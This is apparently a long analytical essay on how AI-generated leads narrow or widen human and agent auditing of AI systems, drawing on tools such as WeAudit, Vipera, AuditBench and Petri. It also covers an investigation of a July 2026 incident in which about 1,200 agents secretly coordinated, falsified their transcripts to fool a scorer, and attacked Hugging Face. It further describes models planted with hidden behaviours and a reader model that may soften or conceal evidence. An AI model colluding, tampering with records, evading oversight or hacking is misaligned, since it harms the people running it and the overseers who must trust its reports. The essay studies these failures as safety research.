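The image-generator study evaluated a tool whose designers had worried about priming from the start. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, first watched 11 members of the public look for harmful biases in pictures. Two read only the first few examples they were given and then tried mostly variations on those. A practitioner who ran such exercises for a company had also seen a small, fixed set of examples lead to audits that resembled those examples. The researchers therefore aimed to help people without "overly priming them towards narrow auditing directions".

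WeAudit's leads were 50 examples that researchers had taken from earlier expert audits, and it contained no AI suggestions. It showed three examples at random whenever a user asked. If someone had already reported a problem about race, for example, it favoured examples about other topics. Users could also see which topics other people had reported most and which they had neglected.

Forty-five students used it for 40 minutes and submitted 164 reports. Those who looked at more examples reported more problems for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77). The examples may not have caused this, since keen users may have done more of both. Students who read many examples often submitted direct variations on them. One student looked at an example comparing professional and unprofessional hairstyles, then immediately reported on professional and unprofessional headshots.

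The display of neglected topics led some people to examine other topics. One student looked into disability because the tool marked it as under-explored, and another started thinking about topics that weren't on the list. Even so, 69% of the labels for affected groups were race or gender, and 80% of the labels for types of harm were stereotyping or erasing social groups. Nobody labelled a report with both sexual orientation and age, or both education and disability.

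The study had no group without the examples, so it is unclear whether they caused this clustering. Race and gender are also the most common topics in some other audits, including audits by teenagers, so people may choose them unprompted. Still, telling people about gaps was not enough to fill them. Several practitioners and users suggested rewards for exploring neglected topics, and one practitioner proposed bonus payments.

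*Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people test an image generator. It uses AI suggestions, partly to encourage divergent thinking. A tester enters a prompt, gets a batch of pictures and adds criteria for comparing them, such as the gender of the doctors shown. An AI labels every picture by each criterion and charts the results. Vipera suggests new criteria by pointing out differences between two pictures, and new prompts by changing words in an existing one, for example from "doctor" to "nurse". It can also draw a tree diagram of what the pictures contain.

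Twenty-four people, four of them expert auditors, tried three versions of the tool for 15 minutes each. Everyone began with a basic version that had neither AI suggestions nor a diagram and finished with the full version, which had both. In between, half had only the diagram and half had only the suggestions. The suggestions increased the number of prompts, pictures and criteria people used. People who had the suggestions without the diagram also reported much less mental effort.

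The AI wrote 87% of the added criteria and 62% of the prompts when testers had suggestions alone, and 78% and 51% in the full version. At 87%, testers would have written as many criteria of their own as before only if the total had risen nearly eightfold. That is unlikely in 15 minutes, so the suggestions almost certainly replaced some of the testers' ideas as well as adding to them. The loss may not matter if the AI's criteria were better, but the testers contributed a smaller share of the variety.

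People also bookmarked fewer charts or pictures per prompt in the full version (0.8) than in the basic one (1.2). Since the full version always came last, tiredness or a shortage of new things to find could explain that drop. The two middle versions both came second, so order can't explain why people saved 1.2 items per prompt with the diagram but 0.9 with the AI suggestions. Each group had only twelve people, and bookmarks are only a rough measure of insights. Still, the pattern fits a search that became broader and shallower.

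Five participants found that the suggestions became repetitive, uninteresting or nonsensical after a while. Changing a word or two in an existing prompt makes results easy to compare but keeps the tester close to the original idea. Other suggestions led to new observations. One participant who had concentrated on image quality and racial diversity noticed, with the AI's help, that every picture showed its subject from the front.

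Many participants noticed mistakes in the AI's labels, but only about half tried to correct them, and many ended up trusting wrong results. An auditor who trusts wrong results may drop a promising criterion because the chart shows nothing unusual.

Starting with the basic version gave everyone something like an independent first pass. One expert valued this. He said that if he had started with the AI versions, he would probably have relied on the guidance and missed what he learned from looking at the pictures. The study can't show whether he was right, because nobody started with the AI.

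The user study in *PersonaTeaming* gave testers more control over where the leads came from. Eleven industry practitioners wrote their own personas, and an AI rewrote test messages to fit those personas. All eleven were surprised by the results and said they would not have thought of those directions, even though they had written the personas. Because each tester's suggestions were based on their own personas, two testers were less likely to get the same leads. However, the evidence that the suggestions widened the testers' search is self-reported, and these testers, too, had worked unaided first.

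The personas also affected how willing people were to escalate towards harmful content. Those writing as themselves were more reluctant than those writing about an invented character. One practitioner said that writing "I" felt too close. A tool that prompts testers to draw on their own lives could therefore widen the range of situations they try but make their tests milder.

Earlier tools tried other ways of sharing control. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) turned experts' auditing strategies into reusable templates that testers could use to direct an AI's suggestions. *Exploring Empty Spaces* (Yeh, Ren and colleagues, 2024) had experienced red-teamers use three AI methods, in random order, to extend an existing collection of test messages. Its tool helps people find and fill the thinly covered parts of a collection. Leads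 that point to these gaps could counteract narrowing directly, if the tool can detect what is missing. Both evaluations focused on how well the tools supported their users, so they do not establish what those users would have examined without the tools.

### What practitioners asked about coverage

Park and colleagues also showed the students' results to four practitioners who worked at or with the same e-commerce platform. Their jobs included running red-teaming programmes, testing systems before release and rating the severity of reported failures. The practitioners used a dashboard that grouped the tests by strategy, failure type and product. They could open any group and read its conversations, including those in which the chatbot behaved well.

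Without those unsuccessful tests, a category with no reported failures could be one the chatbot handles well or one that nobody tested. One practitioner wanted the success rate for each category shown up front, so they wouldn't have to open many rows to work it out.

Another asked who had taken part, what kinds of behaviour the broad "safety" label covered, and whether finer subcategories were available. Hundreds of tests under one label can look thorough even if nearly all of them concern the same few dangers. Similarly, students from one course may all overlook something that an older shopper, or one with a disability, would try immediately.

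The practitioners also asked how recent the Scenario Generator's list of strategies was, whether it kept up with the attacks people now use, and what had led the tool to propose a particular message. One warned that AI-written tests can "converge upon averages", and the group wanted a way to adjust how varied the proposals were. Some worried that a model used to audit another model might reproduce its own blind spots. That concern applied to this study, because the chatbot and the AI agents testing it all ran on versions of Gemini 2.5.

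They also wanted to save successful attacks and run them again after a fix. This is a good way to check whether a known fault is gone, but the saved attacks then become leads for the next round of testing. Of the 51 successes in the assisted session, 34 came from messages that the Scenario Generator wrote. If all 51 were saved as a test set, two-thirds of it would be AI-proposed before the next group of testers added any ideas of their own.

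## AI investigators given another tool's findings

Students who have seen an AI's suggestions can't audit the same chatbot afresh, but researchers can restart an AI investigator from the same point hundreds of times and change only the leads it gets. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with AuditBench. Their experiment on AI agents can show how leads may redirect a search, but not how often or how strongly this happens to people.

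AuditBench consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted. Some behaviours are easy to notice, such as flattering every user, while others appear only in particular situations. One of these is favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another is giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it (training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour) with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

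The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most versions of the experiment it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, or very roughly 19,000 words, it had to name up to ten candidates for the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another AI judged any of them correct. Each version had 16 runs per model, which came to 64 per behaviour and 896 in total.

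Even with ten guesses, the agent that could only chat failed in nearly two-thirds of its runs. A person who received the report from a failed run would have had ten wrong leads.

### What Petri's summaries changed

In one version, the extra tool was a set of findings from Petri, which starts each test conversation from a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario to try. For AuditBench, Petri ran its 106 default scenarios three times on each model, producing about 318 transcripts per model. The investigator agent could read summaries of the 50 that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour, and could open any of them in full.

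| Successful runs | Chat only | Chat and Petri's findings |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |

The gain on deference probably comes from Petri's long conversations. A model may give a correct answer at first and abandon it only when the user insists, so single questions often miss the behaviour.

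The loss on animal welfare is more troubling. The behaviour was still just as easy to find, and the agent still had the chat tool it had used to find it in 60 of 64 runs. But when the agent read the summaries, it probed the model only about a third as often as in runs without them. In half of the runs with summaries, it used those probes to test hypotheses taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised by itself. Reading the summaries didn't directly use up the agent's 25,000-token allowance, which excluded tool output.

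With 50 summaries to read, the agent may have covered more conversations than it would have otherwise, but it chose fewer places to look on its own. Whether this counts as narrowing depends on what counts as examining something. The limit of ten guesses may also have hurt, since every hypothesis borrowed from Petri used up one of the ten.

The gain of 24 runs on deference and the loss of 23 on animal welfare almost cancel out, so the overall drop of about 41 runs out of 896 came from the other twelve behaviours.

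A team could get much of the benefit by giving the summaries to only some of its investigators. Suppose it does two runs on each model. Going by the success rates above, two runs without summaries would have about a 46% chance of finding deference at least once and would almost always find the animal-welfare behaviour. If one of the two runs had summaries, the chances would be about 74% for deference and 97% for the animal-welfare behaviour. These figures assume that all four models with a behaviour are equally hard to audit, so the real chances are probably lower.

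A human auditor might do better or worse than the agent. Someone who knew how Petri chose its transcripts could discount them, while someone short of time might not probe at all. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* warns that such agents sometimes fail in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, which makes them weaker substitutes for human auditors. Still, AuditBench shows that leads can displace a productive search even when the investigator isn't tired, bored or under pressure from a manager. This finding is also directly relevant to any overseer who relies on an investigator agent's report.

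### The scenarios behind the summaries

Sheshadri and colleagues blame much of the result on Petri's default scenarios, which they describe as fairly narrow and largely about high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. They add in their summary of the work that most of these scenarios don't closely match the planted behaviours. The ranking probably narrowed the leads further, because only about one transcript in six reached the agent, and a model that politely declines to help someone trap mice may not look concerning or bizarre.

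None of this makes Petri a bad tool for finding sabotage, but it is a problem when people treat its default output as a general survey of a model. Anthropic somewhat encouraged that reading in its October 2025 launch announcement, *Petri*, when it promised "comprehensive audits possible with minimal researcher effort" from a tool that then had 111 scenarios.

AuditBench used that first version, and the default set has since grown. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January, bringing the total to 181. These include AI agents colluding with each other, conflicts between professional duties and ethics, and a model receiving private information that could clear somebody of wrongdoing. Anthropic's list of the main changes in version 3.0 includes flexibility, realism and closer study of single behaviours, but not a wider default set. *Inspect Petri*, the guide from Meridian Labs,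 the non-profit that now develops the tool, puts the number of built-in scenarios at over 170.

The default set of scenarios is about 60% larger than the one in AuditBench, but the number of scenarios is a poor measure of range. Anthropic's examples of the additions still mostly involve serious misconduct or hard ethical choices. None involves anything like a model growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on, which is one of AuditBench's 14 behaviours. Anthropic advises people writing new scenarios to brainstorm broadly, including about implausible cases, and to draw on real incidents, other safety research and talks with colleagues. These sources are sensible but favour problems that people in the field already discuss.

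Users can also write their own scenarios and scoring criteria. For *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) had to do this because they were looking for hidden preferences, and Petri's defaults target harmful behaviour. They trained one model to prefer owls and another to prefer Fanta, then told Petri to look for preferences without saying which. It identified the owl preference in 37% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%. The researchers then trained a small add-on to imitate each suspect model, which exaggerated the preference, and Petri's success rate rose to 70% for owls and 100% for Fanta. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes a Petri-based system that reproduced all four behaviours from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face after researchers described each one to it.

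In both cases, Petri went well beyond its default scenarios because a person told it what kind of problem to look for. An overseer who doesn't yet suspect a specific problem is more likely to run the defaults.

### Why good evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested how much evidence each tool produced when no agent was using it. Tools that did well on that test often failed to help the investigator. They call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

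In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, in which the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant, the agent never used that tool. The agent used other tools badly. For example, prefilling lets an investigator write the first words of the model's reply, which can push the model into saying something it would normally avoid, but the agent often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

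Other tools distracted the agent, as Petri's summaries did. Honesty steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the agent's success rate even more, to 22.3%. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those confessions.

Some of Petri's leads may have been correct even though following them hurt the agent's results. AuditBench gives credit only for finding the planted behaviour, but all 56 models come from Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model that may have faults of its own. If Petri found one of those faults, investigating it would have been useful as auditing but would have wasted the agent's run in the experiment.

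The remaining explanation is that an agent can have good evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A tool that labels patterns in a model's internal activity gave the agent a very good lead by pointing to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. Petri's summaries of the increasingly cheerful model described its rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy, meaning excessive eagerness to please. The agent may have chosen sycophancy because it was the closest established category, being a familiar fault in AI models and one that Petri looks for.

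Leads about a model's internal activity did sometimes help. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when the same labelling tool pointed to AI governance and regulation. The agent had neglected this topic, and even with the lead it still had to work out what was wrong there.

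The most successful tools gave the agent a varied sample of the model's output. A second AI wrote 20 or 100 different prompts, ran them all and returned every prompt with its result, so the agent didn't have to come up with good prompts itself. The agent could give a hint about what to try.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Petri's findings | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
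| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three methods, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |

User sampling means having the model write what a user might say next. It worked especially well on the models that praised Anthropic's researchers. Some of the users these models invented said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. With user sampling, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely found it with chat alone.

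Both Petri and the varied-prompt tools use a second AI to write prompts. I think the most important difference is that Petri's default scenarios reflect what its developers worry about, and its ranking then keeps the most worrying results. The varied-prompt tools returned everything, including ordinary results that turned out to be informative. But they also gave the agent far more output than it would have collected by itself, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit came from variety and how much from volume.

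Most of the gain came on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, where the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs with varied text completion. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points and most lowered it. Varied prompts would add little on a real model with a well-hidden fault if it resembled the hardest group, as it might.

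### The auditing game with human teams

People have also used tools to look for a planted fault. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of getting high scores in training by means its developers did not intend. They then had four teams of researchers investigate the model without knowing the goal. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found the goal.

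This is encouraging evidence that people with good tools can work out an unfamiliar hypothesis. It reveals little about how each tool affected their search, because four teams are too few to compare and nobody can repeat the exercise after learning the answer.

Anthropic gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that searching the data and inspecting the internals were key to winning. An agent working alone won only 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

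An agent can fixate on its own first idea even without leads from another tool. Running agents separately helps because they don't all have to start with the same idea, and one agent's dead end doesn't stop the others. This raises collective breadth without requiring any single agent to search more widely. If every agent began with the same 50 summaries, much of that advantage could disappear.

People have a similar weakness. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, users who had an AI generate tests for a hypothesis sometimes failed to consider evidence that might disprove it. An AI that can produce dozens of tests on request makes this mistake easier, because a person can collect a lot of support for a hypothesis without asking for a test that could count against it.

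A broader automated search can also leave a person with more to read. Anthropic built another agent to look for any concerning behaviour through hundreds of conversations. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but in doing so it produced many potentially concerning transcripts that a human then had to review.

### A scoring scheme with three categories

A scoring scheme can also prevent a useful lead from reaching anyone, even when the AI notices the problem. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An AI judge scored each test conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could note any bugs it suspected. Human reviewers read the same conversations in full.

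The reviewers identified 30 recurring problems across three batches. Half fit none of the judge's three categories. For example, the ordering agent lost track of what was in the cart or mishandled a customer's confirmation of an order.

The judge noticed many such problems anyway. It wrote 125 notes on a set of 220 conversations, and a keyword search classed 114 of them as describing trouble with the cart or order confirmation. The judge scored 113 of those 114 under "brand voice". An overseer who looked only at the scores would have been led to examine the agent's tone instead of these problems.

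Even a correct category wouldn't have changed the official result, because the company's automatic pass-or-fail check didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, and it passed all 220. It also passed all of an earlier batch of 100, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In another batch, the automatic system caught two of nine recurring problems.

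The zeros are weak evidence that AI judges can't see such defects, because nobody had connected the judge to the check. The misfiled notes are better evidence about leads, because they show that a judge can describe a fault accurately in writing and still send anyone who relies on its scores to the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the check, but they have not tested how much this would help.

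The human review missed defects too. When two people independently labelled a sample of 80 conversations, one flagged 15 as defective and the other flagged nine. They agreed on eight of the 16 conversations that at least one of them flagged, an overlap of 50%. The capture-recapture method described earlier gives an estimate of about 17 defective conversations, one more than the two people found. That estimate is probably too low, because a defect that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other.

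The test conversations also over-represented complicated orders, where the automatic check was weakest, so the check would probably miss a smaller share of defects in ordinary use.

An alternative to a fixed scheme is to build the categories from the transcripts. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, had AI agents label what happened in each transcript, group the labels into categories and continue until new transcripts added almost nothing. On three sets of tasks, the resulting categories covered 73–91% of the failure types that human experts had listed. They also included failures missing from the experts' lists, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out. A team that relied only on the new categories would have lost the 9–27% of failure types that only the experts had listed.

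## An incident investigation that relied on AI readers

Lu and colleagues could compare their AI-made categories with a list from human experts. After a real incident no such list exists, and investigators have to decide what to look for before they know what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes one such investigation, in which AI did nearly all the reading.

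In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises are accidentally impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages. Within hours they could work out the correct answer to any exercise, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. They spent the next few days on joint projects to fool the scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

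Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, on July 30–31, August 5–6 and August 15–16. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the agents' main message board (over 70,000 messages and files). It also let them use its model GPT-5.6 Sol for free, and they used about $400,000 worth.

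Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and one million tokens takes about 50 hours to read at an ordinary pace. If all three investigators had read for twelve hours a day for six days, they could have finished about four transcripts of a million tokens each. Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI, and they are surely right. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, Cotra recalls arriving with the idea that perhaps three models were involved. With AI help, the investigators traced who had written what among 1,200 agents.

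### From 1,300 transcripts to a few excerpts

The investigators' main tool was the "classifier sweep". For each sweep, they named one behaviour, such as trying to warn a human, and had Sol look for it in every transcript, one portion at a time. Sol listed the most relevant entries in each portion, explained what was happening in them and rated each from 1 to 5 for how important or interesting it was. The investigators had written the rating guide with AI help, so the criteria for these ratings also came partly from an AI.

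Other copies of Sol, which the investigators call analysis agents, then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others. They looked up parts of the surrounding transcripts and wrote reports on how common the behaviour was, with the most noteworthy examples. The investigators read some of these reports and then some passages from the transcripts, usually ones an analysis agent had picked out. They also read many of the agents' messages directly, along with a few randomly chosen passages.

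The random selection gave a revealing entry some chance of getting through even if Sol had rated it a 2. But it drew from entries Sol had listed, so an entry missing from the list was unlikely to reach anyone.

The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts. Seven of them show how uneven the human reading was:

| Behaviour | What the sweep turned up | What the investigators did with it |
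|---|---|---|
| Attacking Hugging Face | About 700 agents | Used it for the main count |
| Tampering with transcripts | Many attempts | Followed up and confirmed at least 96 successes |
| Warning humans | Ten hits, of which three to six were real | Reported that no agent went through with it |
| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | No major targets besides OpenAI | Read the analysis quickly |
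| Evading security checks | Frequent attempts, in an earlier version | Had little time for the final version |
| Large joint projects | An analysis that went mostly unused | Had little time to read it |
| Team structures | An analysis that went mostly unused | Had little time to read it |

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators had relied on the agents to choose what to read because there was too much material, but there was also too much in the agents' reports, so the investigators had to choose which of those to read.

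The neglected sweep on large joint projects is a good example. Those projects turned out to matter most, since the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of them. The investigators pieced them together mostly by a different method, tracing individual messages to the agents that wrote and read them. If they had relied on the sweeps alone, they could have left the most important subject unexamined.

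The investigators missed parts of the incident for three reasons. They did not have some of the transcripts, they had not told Sol to look for some behaviours, and Sol missed or understated some of the behaviours it did look for. A better AI reader would fix only the third problem.

### Transcripts missing from the set

On the July visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had found them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the weaknesses the agents used. These roughly 285 transcripts were also leads, though they came from a keyword search. This kind of search favours agents that were breaking in, and it is a poor way to learn what they had been doing beforehand.

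In early August, the investigators tested how much the set of 285 transcripts left out. They took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack, and had an AI search the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. It found the writers of only three of the 15. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for matches the search missed, it estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

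On August 3 the investigators had offered OpenAI a choice between collecting a broader set of transcripts and publishing with a warning about the gaps. OpenAI chose the warning because collecting the rest would take much longer. After the test, OpenAI confirmed the size of the gap and then invited the investigators back to work with a fuller set.

The investigators chose the new set of 1,196 transcripts by whether the agent had interacted with the main board. When they repeated the test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and believe they found the right agent for another six.

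That result shows that the new set covered the board very well. It is weaker evidence of how well the set covered the attack, because both the set and the test started from the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would have been missing from the transcripts, and the test could not have revealed the omission. The old and new sets together came to about 1,300, so roughly 100 of the original 285 were not in the new set. Some of those may have fallen outside its dates, but others may be agents that showed signs of the break-in without matching the search.

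The investigators misunderstood some basic facts while most of the transcripts were missing. They took the recurring word "PHASEONE" for a phase of some large project, but it was the name of two agents, one that had founded the board and another that handed out hundreds of assignments on it. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that they knew the agents issued each other holds and vetoes, but not whether these had any effect or were "some sort of weird play-acting". They could tell only once they had transcripts from both the agents giving the orders and those receiving them. A human reader with the same 285 transcripts would probably have been just as unsure.

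### Questions nobody had asked

Some agents falsified their own records, so that a transcript showed one command when a different one had run. This was important in itself and also affected the evidence the investigators were using. They learned of it only on the last visit, although they had been looking for deception since July.

In July the investigators had an AI check 10 to 30 transcripts for attempts to deceive humans or get around security checks. In early August they checked all 285 for deception aimed at humans. While following up on one of the earlier deception sweeps in mid-August, they found falsified commands that the sweep had missed. They added a sweep for transcript tampering, and after more analysis they had at least 96 clear cases, about 7% of all the transcripts.

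Missing transcripts could explain the July result. If 7% of transcripts contain falsified commands, a random sample of ten will include none almost half the time, and a sample of thirty about one time in ten. But at the same rate, the 285 transcripts in early August would have included about 21, so that set contained evidence of falsification unless it was much rarer there.

The wording of the sweep is a better explanation. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering was to trick the automated scorer, which was neither a human nor a security check. If Sol followed its instructions exactly and looked for deception aimed at humans, it would have passed over most of the falsified commands.

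The wording of the instructions also affected the estimates. The final sweep found that at least 20% of the agents clearly wanted to tamper with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring, were about 50%. Wijk and colleagues think Sol interpreted the final instructions too narrowly. Someone who saw only one of these figures could not tell how much it depended on the definition used.

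Sloan (2026) argues in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph* that people who have an AI read documents for them get answers to their questions but miss the new questions they would have thought of if they had read the documents themselves. The discovery of the falsified commands partly supports this, because the investigators found them when they went back over the results of a sweep about something else.

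An AI can also raise new questions if someone asks it to. The investigators told one agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims were wrong, but it found examples of conflict between the agents that the investigators considered useful. An open-ended search like this gives people more false leads to check, and the investigators were already short of time.

They also say they ran some other sweeps in July that they no longer remember, which is understandable after two days of hurried work. As a result, nobody can now list everything they looked for and failed to find, so it is hard to say which possibilities they ruled out and which they never considered.

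OpenAI set the period under investigation, which ended on July 13, and the agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. It left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Agents broke into OpenAI's own systems after July 13, so that was out of scope too. These limits probably restricted the investigation more than any AI reader did.

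### What Sol missed or played down

Sol's own misses are clearest in cases where the transcripts were available and the instructions covered the behaviour. When OpenAI searched more carefully for the writers of the 15 messages about the attack, it found six of them in the same 285 transcripts where the investigators' AI had found three. The sweep for tampering missed several cases, including one by the agent that founded the board. A sweep for other places where agents were communicating missed one that a sweep for message deletion found.

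Wijk and colleagues think the falsification was often too complex for Sol to follow, and gaps in the transcripts may also have hidden some of it. They therefore treat 96 as a minimum.

How much such misses matter depends on the conclusion. Sol found only three to six agents that even considered telling a human what was going on. If it found just one case in ten, the true number would be 30 to 60, or no more than 5% of the 1,200 agents on the board, so it is fairly safe to conclude that this was rare. Concluding that no agent carried out a sophisticated deception of humans is much riskier, because a single missed case would make that false. Wijk and colleagues accept that they can't rule out stronger examples than the ones they found, especially if there were only a few. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) likewise warned that the account might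 be incomplete, partly because the AI investigators sometimes missed evidence.

The analysis agents also made plainer mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a graph, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them.

Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent with stolen credentials proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the write-up might have overstated the problem. It argued that the other agents on the board had approved the change and that, as far as the agent that proposed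 it knew, the code's owner might have too.

The investigators saw no sign that either analysis agent was lying. But the review, which was supposed to be a check, moved further from their own reading of the case. Two copies of the same model are likely to share a slant, so a second opinion from the same model may only make people more confident in that slant.

When an AI reader's summary understates how serious a deception was, investigators can easily overlook it. Someone with a thousand pages of summaries will look up the passages that sound serious, and has little reason to open a transcript if the summary describes the deception as routine.

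Wijk and colleagues say that their own impressions were probably biased in this way. They worry that the examples Sol chose, and how it described them, made the agents seem better intentioned than they were. They also worry that Sol made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated, which would affect some of their most striking findings, including their account of how well the agents worked together. Their findings on how many messages there were and who wrote them are more reliable, because the investigators could check those against the board itself.

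They believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors and written more useful reports. Changing Sol's instructions helped somewhat. A human would have needed years to read all the transcripts, however, so the realistic alternative was a more accurate account of far fewer of them.

### What became clear only on the last visit

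Greenblatt did most of the transcript analysis. In a post on X after the report came out, he half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. He wrote that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. One reason is that a single analysis agent could take in only a tiny fraction of the material. It had to delegate anything larger to other agents, and it may have had as much trouble getting useful work out of them as the investigators had with it.

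By his account, the investigators did not learn about the falsified commands, the agent that had coordinated much of the work or the overall structure of the joint projects until the last visit. They now consider these parts of the story key, and they reached a decent understanding of many of them only on the final day of that visit.

They had already sent OpenAI a draft of their report on August 7. In it, they warned correctly that they might be missing important events, but they could not identify which ones. If they had published the draft, readers would have had a detailed account of the attack that left out most of what the agents were trying to achieve.

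Cotra credits the breakthrough mostly to the fuller set of transcripts, and the tracing results support her. But the investigators had also added four new sweeps and gained several days' experience with the material, and OpenAI had raised the amount of text they could put through Sol each minute to ten times the July limit. Nobody can say how far they would have got if only the transcripts or only the questions had changed.

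Greenblatt concludes that incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI is getting better at helping people understand them. One investigation can't establish a trend. He points out, though, that this case may have been easier than future ones because the agents wrote out their reasoning and messages in ordinary language. Investigators who could see only the agents' actions would have had much less to search.

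### Which model should read the records

Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model, but about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model to report on an incident in which other copies of it had taken part. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, understands the research model to be a version of Sol trained to be more persistent. If so, the AI reader was also closely related to the other agents.

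Several critics objected to this. Some said it might be tolerable for now but would be unacceptable if models were scheming together. Sloan pointed out that a sneaky model could read all the messages and report that it had found nothing.

The investigators largely agree. Wijk and colleagues say their method offered no protection against a deceptive reader, and that reading so many transcripts of agents helping each other might have made Sol more inclined to do the same. Cotra said in the interview that if Sol had held back the most worrying material, the investigators would have found it very hard to tell. They noticed no lies, but they aren't confident they would have noticed them.

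The problems they noticed look more like poor judgement than loyalty. Sol supplied most of the evidence for a very damaging account of OpenAI's models, including Sol itself. A model trying to protect the agents would also have had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well they coordinated. The softened summaries fit either explanation. Overall, the evidence is only weak reassurance, because a reader that was good at hiding things would have left few signs of it.

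Using another company's model would have reduced the conflict but created a confidentiality problem. OpenAI let the investigators publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so it would probably not have wanted to send a competitor all 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues do not say whether they asked to use a different model.

An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, would have avoided that problem. Hugging Face used one, GLM 5.2, to analyse its own records of the attack. It had tried commercial models first, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators at OpenAI also had trouble with Sol's filters until the company gave them a version without them, which they describe as crucial to their work. Without similar help, an outside team might be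 unable to use the most capable models to read the evidence.

A less capable model might also have missed more than Sol did, but it could still have been useful alongside Sol. If the investigators had run an unrelated model on a few dozen of the same transcripts, they could have compared what the two models picked out and estimated how much Sol was missing.

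## Code reviewers who start from an AI review

Nobody could say how much Sol missed at OpenAI, because nobody knew everything the transcripts contained. In code review, researchers can avoid this problem by planting defects in a program and counting how many the reviewers find.

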